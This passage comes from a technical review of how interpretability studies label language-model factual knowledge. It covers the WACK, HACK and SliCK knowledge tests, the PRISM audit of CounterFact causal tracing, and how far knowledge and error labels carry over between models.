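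If all six answers are right, the question counts as known. If none is right, it counts as unknown, and the wrong answers go into the dataset as errors from ignorance. WACK leaves out questions with one to five right answers. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, a successor to WACK with the same test and models, give the shares:

| Model | Questions | 6 of 6 right | 1–5 right | None right |
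|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

The models have similar totals, but similar totals do not mean that they know the same questions.

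### Eliciting errors on known questions

In the second stage, the model gets the known questions again, with different text before them. A row counts as factually correct if the greedy answer is still right, and as an error despite knowledge if it is now wrong. Simhi and colleagues use four prompt settings, from mild to strong.

In the Truthful setting, the prompt begins with one of ten instructions to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." In the Persona setting, one of ten characters, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender, asks for help with some very hard questions. Both settings add one worked example with a correct answer.

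The Alice-Bob setting uses a text with deliberate spelling mistakes about two students taking a difficult test. Alice is the smarter of the two, Bob has to answer, and half marks are enough to pass. In the Snowballing setting, three worked examples with wrong answers come before the question, such as one that gives helium as the element with the symbol H. Simhi and colleagues draw these examples from a pool of 20 that they made with ChatGPT.

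The share of known questions that the models then got wrong varied with the setting. The ranges cover the three models:

| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the Snowballing setting produced 1,675 errors despite knowledge and 14,154 correct answers. The Persona setting produced only 767 errors. A researcher who needs many examples therefore has a reason to choose Snowballing, but its examples are the hardest to interpret. After three wrong answers in a row, the model may give a fourth because it is imitating the pattern. Such errors may have little to do with those that users see in normal use.

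An earlier version of the method, in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), made the problem worse by replacing "answer" with "wrong answer" in the prompts that contained false examples. A model that then gave a wrong answer was doing what the prompt requested. The later WACK prompts use plain "answer", and *HACK* replaces Snowballing with a Realistic setting. For this setting, the researchers wrote 56 ordinary-looking prompts, had people check that they seemed neutral, and used ten. These still produced errors on 3.7 to 5.2 per cent of known TriviaQA questions and 7.1 to 10.6 per cent of known Natural Questions, so models can make errors despite knowing the answer even when the prompt contains no false examples.

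### How far to trust the known and unknown labels

Nobody has an independent record of what a language model knows, so Simhi and colleagues checked their labels indirectly, by seeing whether other reasonable versions of the test gave the same ones. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they changed one setting of a baseline version at a time: the worked examples, the temperature, the number of samples or the length of the answers. This gave eight versions and 28 pairs to compare. On average, two versions gave the same label (known, unknown or in between) for 93.6 per cent of questions with Llama, 92.7 per cent with Mistral and 92.2 per cent with Gemma. The lowest agreement, about 80 per cent, involved the version with no worked examples.

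Simhi and colleagues conclude that the choice of settings should not matter much. That seems fair for most of the labels, but agreement between versions does not show that the labels are accurate. All eight versions rely on the model to output the exact answer, so they would all miss a fact that the model encodes but does not output.

The remaining disagreement between versions of the knowledge test also matters for the rarer labels. On average, 6 to 8 per cent of labels changed between versions, while the models got about 4 to 6 per cent of known TriviaQA questions wrong in the mild settings. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes questions that moved between "unknown" and "in between". But they are close enough that some errors despite knowledge may reflect answers that were unstable all along. A useful control would be to repeat the neutral test with different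 worked examples and count how many known questions the model then gets wrong.

Exact matching can also mark a right answer as wrong because of its wording. *HACK* reports a manual check of 40 randomly chosen answers that the procedure had classed as wrong, one of which was essentially correct. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 40 the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent.

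As another check, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text. The models then corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors they had made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2 per cent of those they had made from ignorance. This difference partly results from how the errors were labelled. The models had answered the questions in the first group correctly six times out of six, so it is unsurprising that another change of prompt often brought back the right answer.

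*HACK* uses activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it answers. The researchers averaged the states for correct answers and for wrong ones, took the difference, and added a multiple of it at 48 attention heads. They reason that steering adds no outside facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors classed as made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 per cent of those classed as made from ignorance. The gap appeared in all three models and all four prompt settings. This supports the distinction for groups of questions but doesn't verify individual labels, because steering left most of the errors on known questions uncorrected and corrected some on supposedly unknown ones.

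### Degrees of knowledge

The definition of "known" differs even between versions of WACK. In the earlier version, which Simhi and colleagues applied to Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned relative Goat-7B, a question counted as known if at least four of the model's five sampled answers were correct. The later version requires six out of six. A question that a model answers correctly four times in five would count as known in the earlier dataset but would probably be missing from the later one.

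At the other end of the range, a small number of attempts can make a weakly held fact look absent. Suppose that a model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of samples and that its greedy answer is wrong. The probability that all five samples are also wrong is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so WACK would label the question unknown more often than not.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, use a more thorough test called SliCK. For every question they write ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples about the same relation. The model gives one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 for each prompt, or 170 answers in all. They then calculate the share of correct greedy answers and the share of correct samples, and define four categories:

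| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For instance, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model correctly answered "Punta Gorda" on some prompts but "Belmopan" on others, so that question is MaybeKnown. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and the correct answer, "Journalist", appeared only in the samples, so that question is WeaklyKnown.

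SliCK's MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown categories together make up 40 per cent of the questions, while the middle group that WACK discards is about 5 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gekhman and colleagues used a different model (PaLM 2-S) and different questions. But WACK repeats one prompt at a low temperature, which tends to produce the same answer each time, while SliCK varies the worked examples. This difference in method may explain much of why WACK's middle group is so small. If so, many of the questions WACK labels "known" or "unknown" would be intermediate under other prompts.

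In a better check of their categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on several mixtures of questions and tested it on separate questions that they had already sorted. When they stopped training at the best point, the models answered 95 to 99 per cent of HighlyKnown questions correctly, 53 to 70 per cent of MaybeKnown, 7 to 14 per cent of WeaklyKnown and less than 2 per cent of Unknown. So the categories predicted how the model would do later, under different conditions. When they used fewer than ten prompts to sort the questions, accuracy on those labelled Unknown was higher, which suggests that the shorter test had put some known facts in that category.

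Sorting the full dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model, and Gekhman and colleagues give this as a reason for studying only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts its questions into the same categories in the same way. A researcher building an interpretability dataset could reduce the number of runs by using the full test only on questions that pass a shorter one. They could also publish the number of right answers for each question so that others can choose their own cut-off.

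### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Even 170 answers may not reveal a fact that is present in the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks answers, whether or not it produces them. Let Ω be all the pairs that combine a correct answer a with a plausible wrong answer ã to the question q, and let S be a method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge of the answer is then

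K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / |Ω|

If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer scores higher than three of the wrong ones, K is 0.75. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use hidden states. If an internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

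The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct. In all three models, the probe ranked answers better than any external score, with an average relative improvement of 40 per cent.

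On 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. On 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. WACK and SliCK would almost certainly label these questions unknown.

As with any probe, a good ranking does not show that the model could use the information when answering. The gap also varied, from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma, so the same output test would probably undercount Gemma's knowledge by more than Llama's. Part of an apparent difference in knowledge between two models could therefore be a difference in which facts they can output.

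Other work suggests that the problem is larger for newer and more capable models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in its benchmark. Many of their errors came from failures of recall, especially on rare facts and on questions that reverse the usual direction. Models recalled some of these facts when allowed to reason before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning produced correct answers that models would almost never give without it, even over many attempts. The gains came mostly from better recall rather than from breaking questions into steps. WACK's five-token answers leave no room for such reasoning.

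Training can bring out hidden facts too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its rare correct answers, after which the model gives them reliably. The training supplied no new facts, so the earlier wrong answers had not shown that the model lacked the facts. An "unknown" label may therefore become false after further training on other questions, even if that training doesn't teach the model the fact.

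A researcher might try to avoid the problem by asking the model to verify an answer instead of generating one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared these abilities by teaching invented facts to eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and later training on unrelated facts harmed verification less than generation. A verification test would therefore find some facts that WACK misses.

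But asking a model whether an answer is correct could also overcount the facts it knows. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models generated the new answer but still accepted both answers as correct. A researcher who asked only whether the old answer was correct would record it as known, although the model no longer generates it.

These findings weaken the label "unknown" much more than the label "known". If a model answers correctly in six attempts out of six, it can produce the answer under those conditions, and a study of recall can use the example once it has ruled out heuristics. WACK has no such filter, so the model may answer some of its "known" questions by relying on a name or a template. The problem is greater for a probe meant to separate known from unknown facts, because some of its "unknown" training examples may be facts that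 the model has stored. The label "not recalled under this test" would describe those examples more accurately.

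## Do interpretability results depend on which examples are used?

Building a PRISM dataset takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if separating recall from heuristics and guesswork changes what researchers find inside the model. Saynova and colleagues tested whether it does for two influential accounts of fact recall. Researchers had based both accounts on prompts they selected only because the model completed them correctly.

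### Two accounts of fact recall

In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and found two places where restoring a state recovered much of the right answer's probability. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. To find out which sublayers were responsible, they restored the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6.

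Meng and colleagues then restored states at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs instead made no similar difference. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

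They also changed facts by editing the weights of one such sublayer. This gives the claim about location only limited independent support because, as Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing weights outside the places where tracing had located them. The claim therefore rests mostly on the traces, and so on the prompts used to produce them.

Geva and colleagues followed in 2023 with a three-step account based on GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early MLP sublayers first add information about the subject at its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from the subject's position.

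For the first step, they read the subject's last token with the logit lens and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, cancelling early MLP sublayers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30 per cent. For the other steps, they used attention knockout to block attention from the last position. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

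Both studies averaged over correct completions, but individual traces in the first study differed a great deal. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", a title that would suggest France for many other women too. In another trace, no MLP states within the subject's name were decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

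### An audit of the CounterFact prompts

How many of the correct completions involved recall? Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which they treat as the basis of the 2022 claim. (Meng and colleagues report averages over a sample of 1,000.) The audit found signs of heuristics in 510 prompts: prompt bias in 335, name bias in 155 and both in 20. About 365 prompts had subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views, so GPT-2 XL is unlikely to have memorised those facts. These groups overlap:

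| Page views of the subject | Possible heuristic | No heuristic found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

The totals fall 28 short of 1,209, presumably because some subjects had no page-view score. Only 478 prompts, about 40 per cent of the set, have popular subjects and no sign of a heuristic, and so look like exact recall. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because PRISM needs several wordings of each fact to detect guesswork and CounterFact has only one.

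But 478 could also be too low. PRISM's filters show only that a heuristic was available to the model, not that it was used. A model that has stored Astrid Lindgren's birthplace would probably also answer "Sweden" when asked where "Astrid Lindgren" is a common name. By the audit's counts, the name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could check, or 85 per cent (the paper reports 92.5 per cent). The prompt filter has a similar weakness. Relations such as religion have few common answers, so the right one may well be in the model's top ten for any subject.

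The table gives another reason for caution. The filters flagged 47 per cent of the prompts about obscure subjects and 41 per cent of those about popular ones. If the filters and page views were both good guides to memorisation, the gap should be wider. A six-point difference is weak support for using the two measures together, although Saynova and colleagues take the overlap as a reason to do so.

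The model hardly needs the subject to answer some prompts, a defect that is harder to dispute. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the model's answer more probable, and for another 37 it reduced the probability by less than 40 per cent. For example, "hockey" is the likely answer to a prompt that ends with "plays the sport of ice", whoever the subject is. Causal tracing on such prompts cannot find where the model recalls a fact about the subject.

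Eight of the dataset's prompts contain the word "not". One says that the language used by Louis Bonaparte "is not the language of the", and the dataset counts "French" as correct. This happened because Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each template until it generated the object, then used everything before the object as the prompt. They reused these prompts on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so these larger models had to complete some sentences partly written by GPT-2 XL.

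### Causal tracing by scenario

Saynova and colleagues next traced 1,000 rows from each of the four PRISM sets for GPT-2 XL. A raw indirect effect is a difference between probabilities, so completions with high probabilities can dominate an average. To give each row more equal weight, they calculated the share of the lost probability that restoring a state recovers:

share recovered = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / |P_clean − P_corrupted|

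Suppose noise lowers the probability of one answer from 0.30 to 0.10, and restoring a state raises it to 0.20. For another answer, noise lowers the probability from 0.03 to 0.01, and restoring the state raises it to 0.02. The probability rises by 0.10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, but the share recovered is one half in both. This share was limited to between −1 and 1.

Only exact recall produced the clear peak in the MLP states of the middle layers at the subject's last token. Those states were not important for generic text, which fits the idea that they retrieve stored facts. Late-layer states at the prompt's last token were decisive for generic text and guesswork. No position was decisive for heuristics recall, although the subject's last token mattered more than it did for generic text. The results for Llama 2 7B and 13B support the same conclusions.

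The researchers also combined 330 rows of exact recall with 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork. The average for this mixture again showed the mid-layer peak, even though two-thirds of the rows came from scenarios without a clear peak of their own. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. If a fraction w of the rows involves exact recall, the average effect at a given state is

average = w × (effect for recall) + (1 − w) × (effect for other rows)

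Suppose restoring the mid-layer states recovers 40 per cent of the lost probability on recall prompts and 10 per cent on all others. If a third of the prompts are recall prompts (w = 0.33), the average is about 20 per cent. If restoring other positions recovers only 5 per cent, the plot still has an obvious peak, and a reader could easily take it as typical of all the prompts.

Suppose that two models behave exactly like this, but 60 per cent of the prompts elicit recall in the first model and 20 per cent in the second. The averages are 28 and 16 per cent. The first model appears to depend much more on its middle layers, but the models differ only in how many prompts elicit recall.

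Using raw effects makes the problem worse. If noise removes 30 percentage points of probability from recalled answers and five from the others, then about 92 per cent of the average in the one-third mixture comes from the recalled answers. Saynova and colleagues found a stronger peak without the adjustment. They suggest that a difference between the raw and adjusted results may reveal a mixed dataset, which is a useful check because it needs no scenario labels.

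The exact recall rows support the 2022 claim about fact recall more clearly than the mixture does, and none of this overturns that claim. But a correct completion is not enough to identify recall. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture experiment doesn't prove that CounterFact is itself a mixture. The evidence for that comes from the audit, whose counts are uncertain.

### Attention knockout by scenario

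Attention knockout also gave different results for each scenario. The table shows approximate peak reductions in the answer's probability. The PRISM results are for GPT-2 XL, and the CounterFact results are what Geva and colleagues reported for GPT-2 and GPT-J.

| Examples | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, correct completions | 60% | 35–45% |
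| PRISM, exact fact recall | 80% | 15% |
| PRISM, guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| PRISM, heuristics recall | Little or none | 20% |
| PRISM, generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

(For heuristics recall, the paper assigns the 20 per cent to "non-relation" positions, apparently meaning words outside the subject.)

The large effect of blocking the subject holds for exact recall and, more weakly, for guesswork, but that of blocking the other words does not hold for exact recall. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study had averaged over recall and guesswork. An even mixture of the two would give 60 per cent for the subject, which matches the earlier result, and about 33 per cent for the other words, which is a little lower than the earlier result.

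Word order could also explain part of the difference. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position of a prompt usually harms the prediction, whatever token is there. When they left that position unblocked, the peak effect of blocking the subject fell from 60 to 40 per cent. Most PRISM templates begin with the subject, so blocking the subject nearly always blocks the first position, and blocking the other words rarely does. In CounterFact, the subject comes first in some prompts and later in others. This difference alone could raise the figure for the subject in PRISM and lower the figure for the other words.

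However, it can't easily explain the differences between the PRISM scenarios. The generic sentences also begin with their subject, but blocking the subject reduced the probability by only 7 per cent. Comparisons between the PRISM scenarios are therefore better evidence than the comparison with CounterFact.

Saynova and colleagues separated heuristics recall into its two main types, answers based on prompt bias and answers based on name bias. Blocking the subject clearly raised the probability of prompt-bias answers and slightly lowered that of name-bias answers. This makes sense, because prompt-bias answers come from the template and only name-bias answers need the subject. The near-zero average for heuristics recall therefore combines effects in opposite directions, and a study that found no effect of the subject in such a set could be wrong about both types.

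The scenarios also differed in where the answer first appeared. Geva and colleagues had used the logit lens to check whether the top token in each attention sublayer's output at the end of the prompt matched the model's eventual answer. The two matched in at least one layer for 68 per cent of GPT-2's completions. Exact recall gave higher rates than that earlier study, and guesswork gave much lower ones. In generic text and heuristics recall, the answer emerged mainly from MLP sublayers at the last token. The account in which attention extracts the answer from the subject therefore fits exact recall well but the other scenarios less well.

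### Predicting the scenario from the traces

If the scenarios produce different causal tracing results, it should be possible to predict the scenario from those results. Saynova and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network with 50 hidden units for each model. Its input was the causal tracing effects across all layers at three positions: the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. They used 750 rows per scenario for training and 1,000 others for testing. Accuracy was about 73 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 78 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 74 per cent for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

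The overall accuracy conceals large differences between scenarios:

| True scenario | Correctly classified, GPT-2 XL | Correctly classified, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 72% | 87% |
| Heuristics recall | 74% | 66% |
| Guesswork | 55% | 64% |
| Generic language modelling | 91% | 94% |

Generic text was the easiest to classify, perhaps partly because its sentences come from Wikipedia instead of short templates. For GPT-2 XL, the network misclassified 52 of 250 exact recall rows as heuristics recall, and 28 of 250 heuristics recall rows as exact recall.

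These scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the paper does not mention keeping all wordings of a fact on the same side of the train-test split.

Training such a network to sort prompts for a new model requires scenario labels for that model, so a researcher would have to build a PRISM dataset first. Selecting prompts this way would also be circular in a study of where recall happens, because the prompts would be chosen for traces that already had the expected shape.

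### Other differences between the sets

Apart from the process behind the answer, the most important difference between the scenario sets is the probability of their completions. The main traces use each scenario's most probable completions. When Saynova and colleagues used the least probable ones, the state at the last token of the prompt had larger effects in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Large effects at the last token also distinguished guesswork from exact recall.

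Some of the apparent difference between those two scenarios could therefore come from a difference in probability. Saynova and colleagues suggest that their test of confidence, which counts how many wordings produce the same answer, may be too crude, or that models may work differently when they assign an answer a low probability. Comparing recall and guesswork rows with equal probabilities would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

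This matters for a second model even when the scenario labels are right. Suppose two models both recall that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, but one gives "Singapore" a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.1. The prompt is a valid example of recall for both models, but their traces may still differ.

Another difference is that the heuristics set has invented subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests this matters. It distinguishes between errors based on associations a model learned in training and errors with no such basis. When a model makes the first kind of error, such as giving "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace, its hidden states largely overlap with those behind correct factual answers.

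If Cheang and colleagues are right, the mid-layer peak may appear whenever a model retrieves something it has learned about a familiar subject, even if that isn't the fact being tested. PRISM can't rule that out, because its heuristics set has no familiar subjects. In that case, the peak would still be evidence of stored associations, but weaker evidence that the model had stored the fact being tested.

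The boundary between recall and heuristics may not be sharp either. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) measured how much each attention head directly adds to the score of each possible next token, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some heads attend to the subject and promote words associated with it, whatever the prompt is about. One promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Other heads attend to the relation and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" scores highest because both kinds of head promote it.

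On this account, the template normally contributes to recall by making common answers more likely. PRISM's prompt filter could then exclude a fact that the model does recall, because the template also makes the right answer likely. The subject would also contribute more to some answers than to others, so two datasets containing only "recall" could still give different averages if their templates contribute different amounts. Chughtai and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is among the top ten tokens, so their sample probably includes some weakly held facts.

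### Other datasets and newer models

Results can change with the examples even when the model stays the same and nobody has sorted the prompts by scenario. For example, Yu and colleagues used 200 prompts about capital cities to choose the attention head with which they made Pythia-1.4B copy false capitals from the prompt.

When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer copied answers, and more answers that were neither. They examined the head's weights and found that it mainly promotes geographical words. A researcher who had tested only capitals might reasonably have called the head a general memory head.

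*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* is the closest replication of the original tracing work for newer models. It covers 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and confirms the role of early MLP sublayers in the GPT models. But it uses 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts and does not separate them by scenario. If the audit's 40 per cent applied to every model, a random sample of 100 would usually contain between 30 and 50 prompts that elicit exact recall. That variation is enough to change the height of a peak, even without differences in what the models know.

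The same study also shows that results can depend heavily on the type of intervention. In its Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but holding them at corrupted values made little difference. The researchers again found a large role for early attention only when they removed the outputs completely. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes retrieval as spread across separate parts of the network, which would make a single average peak a poor summary even for exact recall.

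The comparison between scenarios covers only GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Saynova and colleagues traced each model on its own dataset and do not report running one model's PRISM set on another. Their results show that the mix of scenarios can change the average, but they don't measure how much the mix changes when a researcher reuses a dataset on a second model.

Suppose a researcher copied 1,000 exact recall rows, and the second model recalled the fact in 700 of them but guessed in the other 300. With the illustrative effects of 40 per cent for recall and 10 per cent for guessing, the peak would fall from 40 to 31 per cent. It would still look like a normal recall peak, so the researcher couldn't tell from the plot that 300 of the labels were false.

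## Do different models know, and get wrong, the same questions?

A researcher who copies labels from one model to another needs to know how many of them will become false. Simhi and colleagues measured this for two of their WACK labels, "known" and "error despite knowledge", using Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared the models' sets of questions by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

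J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. For the sets of questions that two models know, J was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions.

### How many known questions carry over

J is lower than the share of one model's known questions that the other also knows. If two models each know n questions and have x of them in common, together they know 2n − x. So J = x / (2n − x), which gives

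x / n = 2J / (1 + J)

A J of 0.8 therefore means that one model reliably answers 89 per cent of the questions the other does, and a J of 0.6 means 75 per cent. Llama reliably answers 7,038 of the Natural Questions and Mistral 7,108. If their J were 0.6, they would share about 5,300 of these questions, and a researcher who used Llama's whole list to study Mistral would include about 1,700 that Mistral does not reliably answer.

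Some of this loss comes from the test rather than the models, because 6 to 8 per cent of a model's TriviaQA labels changed between versions of the knowledge test. A J of 0.8 between different models is high, given that two tests of a single model would have a J of only about 0.9 if all those changes moved questions into or out of "known".

Two models with nothing in common would also overlap by chance. If one knows a share p of the questions and the other a share q, chance alone gives

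J = pq / (p + q − pq)

The models clearly share more knowledge than chance would produce. Llama knows 66.0 per cent of the TriviaQA questions and Mistral 64.6 per cent, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.48. On Natural Questions it is 0.18. Leaving out the questions that a model answered correctly one to five times out of six raises these chance levels to 0.51 and 0.19.

Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge differs more on Natural Questions. But J also depends on how many questions the models know. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

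k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models have the same result, with both passing or both failing the knowledge test, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For Llama and Mistral, the published figures imply the same result on about 85 per cent of questions in each collection. The resulting k is about 0.68 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions, which is no real difference given that the J values are rounded. Fewer known questions carry over on Natural Questions mainly because the models know fewer of its questions.

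### Errors on questions that both models know

The questions that models get wrong despite knowing the answer overlap much less. Among questions that both models know, Simhi and colleagues found J values from 0.1 to 0.36 in the Snowballing and Persona settings. If both models made the same number of errors, these values would mean that they shared between 18 and 53 per cent of them.

| Examples compared | Measured J | Share that carries over | J by chance |
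|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, TriviaQA | About 0.8 | 89% | 0.48 |
| Known questions, Natural Questions | About 0.6 | 75% | 0.18 |
| Errors despite knowledge | 0.1–0.36 | 18–53% | 0.02–0.13 |

The chance levels for errors assume that each model errs as often on the shared questions as on all the questions it knows. The level is 0.07 for Llama and Mistral with the Snowballing prompt on TriviaQA. It ranges from 0.02 for Llama and Gemma (Persona, TriviaQA) to 0.13 for Mistral and Gemma (Snowballing, Natural Questions). An overlap of 0.1 would be more than four times the lowest level but no higher than the highest. An overlap of 0.36 is well above chance for every pair.

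If one model makes more errors than the other, the share of errors that carries over depends on which model the dataset was built for. With snowballing, Llama made 1,675 errors on TriviaQA and Mistral made 2,841. If J were 0.2 for these two sets, they would share about 750 errors, which is 45 per cent of Llama's but only 26 per cent of Mistral's. Even if Mistral repeated all of Llama's errors, J would be only 0.59.

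For a copied error to remain valid, the second model must also know the answer to the question. Multiplying the two shares gives about 16 to 47 per cent on TriviaQA and 14 to 40 per cent on Natural Questions. These figures may be too high, because a model probably makes more of its errors on facts it knows less reliably, which other models are less likely to know.

The label "factually correct" carries over better, because a model usually answers correctly when it knows the answer. With the Persona prompt, Mistral correctly answered 94 per cent of the TriviaQA questions it knew. If Mistral also knows 89 per cent of Llama's correct examples, about 84 per cent of them should be correct examples for Mistral too. A copied dataset would therefore have relatively few false labels among the examples marked correct, but many among those marked as errors.

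A new prompt can change a model's errors too. Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral's errors differed between all four prompt settings. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) later compared two prompts on the same model, the Alice-Bob text and a child's request for help with a school project. The two sets of errors had a J of only 0.3 to 0.5. The studies used different filters and numbers of questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the higher overlaps between models fall within this range. Some of the low overlap between models may therefore be due to the instability of these errors rather than a lasting difference between the models.

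### Confident errors

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* is mainly about high-certainty errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. These might be more stable than errors in which the model is uncertain between two answers. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but when the question followed a child's request, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

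Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and how much sampled answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, between 10 and 40 per cent had certainty above the cut-off. They found these high-certainty errors in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, in the instruction-tuned versions of all three, and in Gemma-2-27B.

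Across the two prompts, a model's confident errors had a J of 0.07 to 0.36. Random subsets of the same size, drawn from all its errors, had a J of 0.02 to 0.13, so confident errors recur more than chance would predict. But even at a J of 0.36, only about half of them recur when the prompt changes. Among errors made with both prompts, confidence was more stable, with a J of 0.34 to 0.73 when certainty was measured by probability.

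These comparisons are all within one model, so they don't show whether another model would make the same confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues again found that the three base models make different errors on facts they all know, but this comparison did not separate confident errors from others.

### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

The models in the WACK comparison have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Studies of larger models usually count every wrong answer without checking whether the model knows the right one. Many of these studies use multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong option.

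*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on HELM, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often. In the HELM regression, a pair in which each model was one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 percentage points more often than an average pair.

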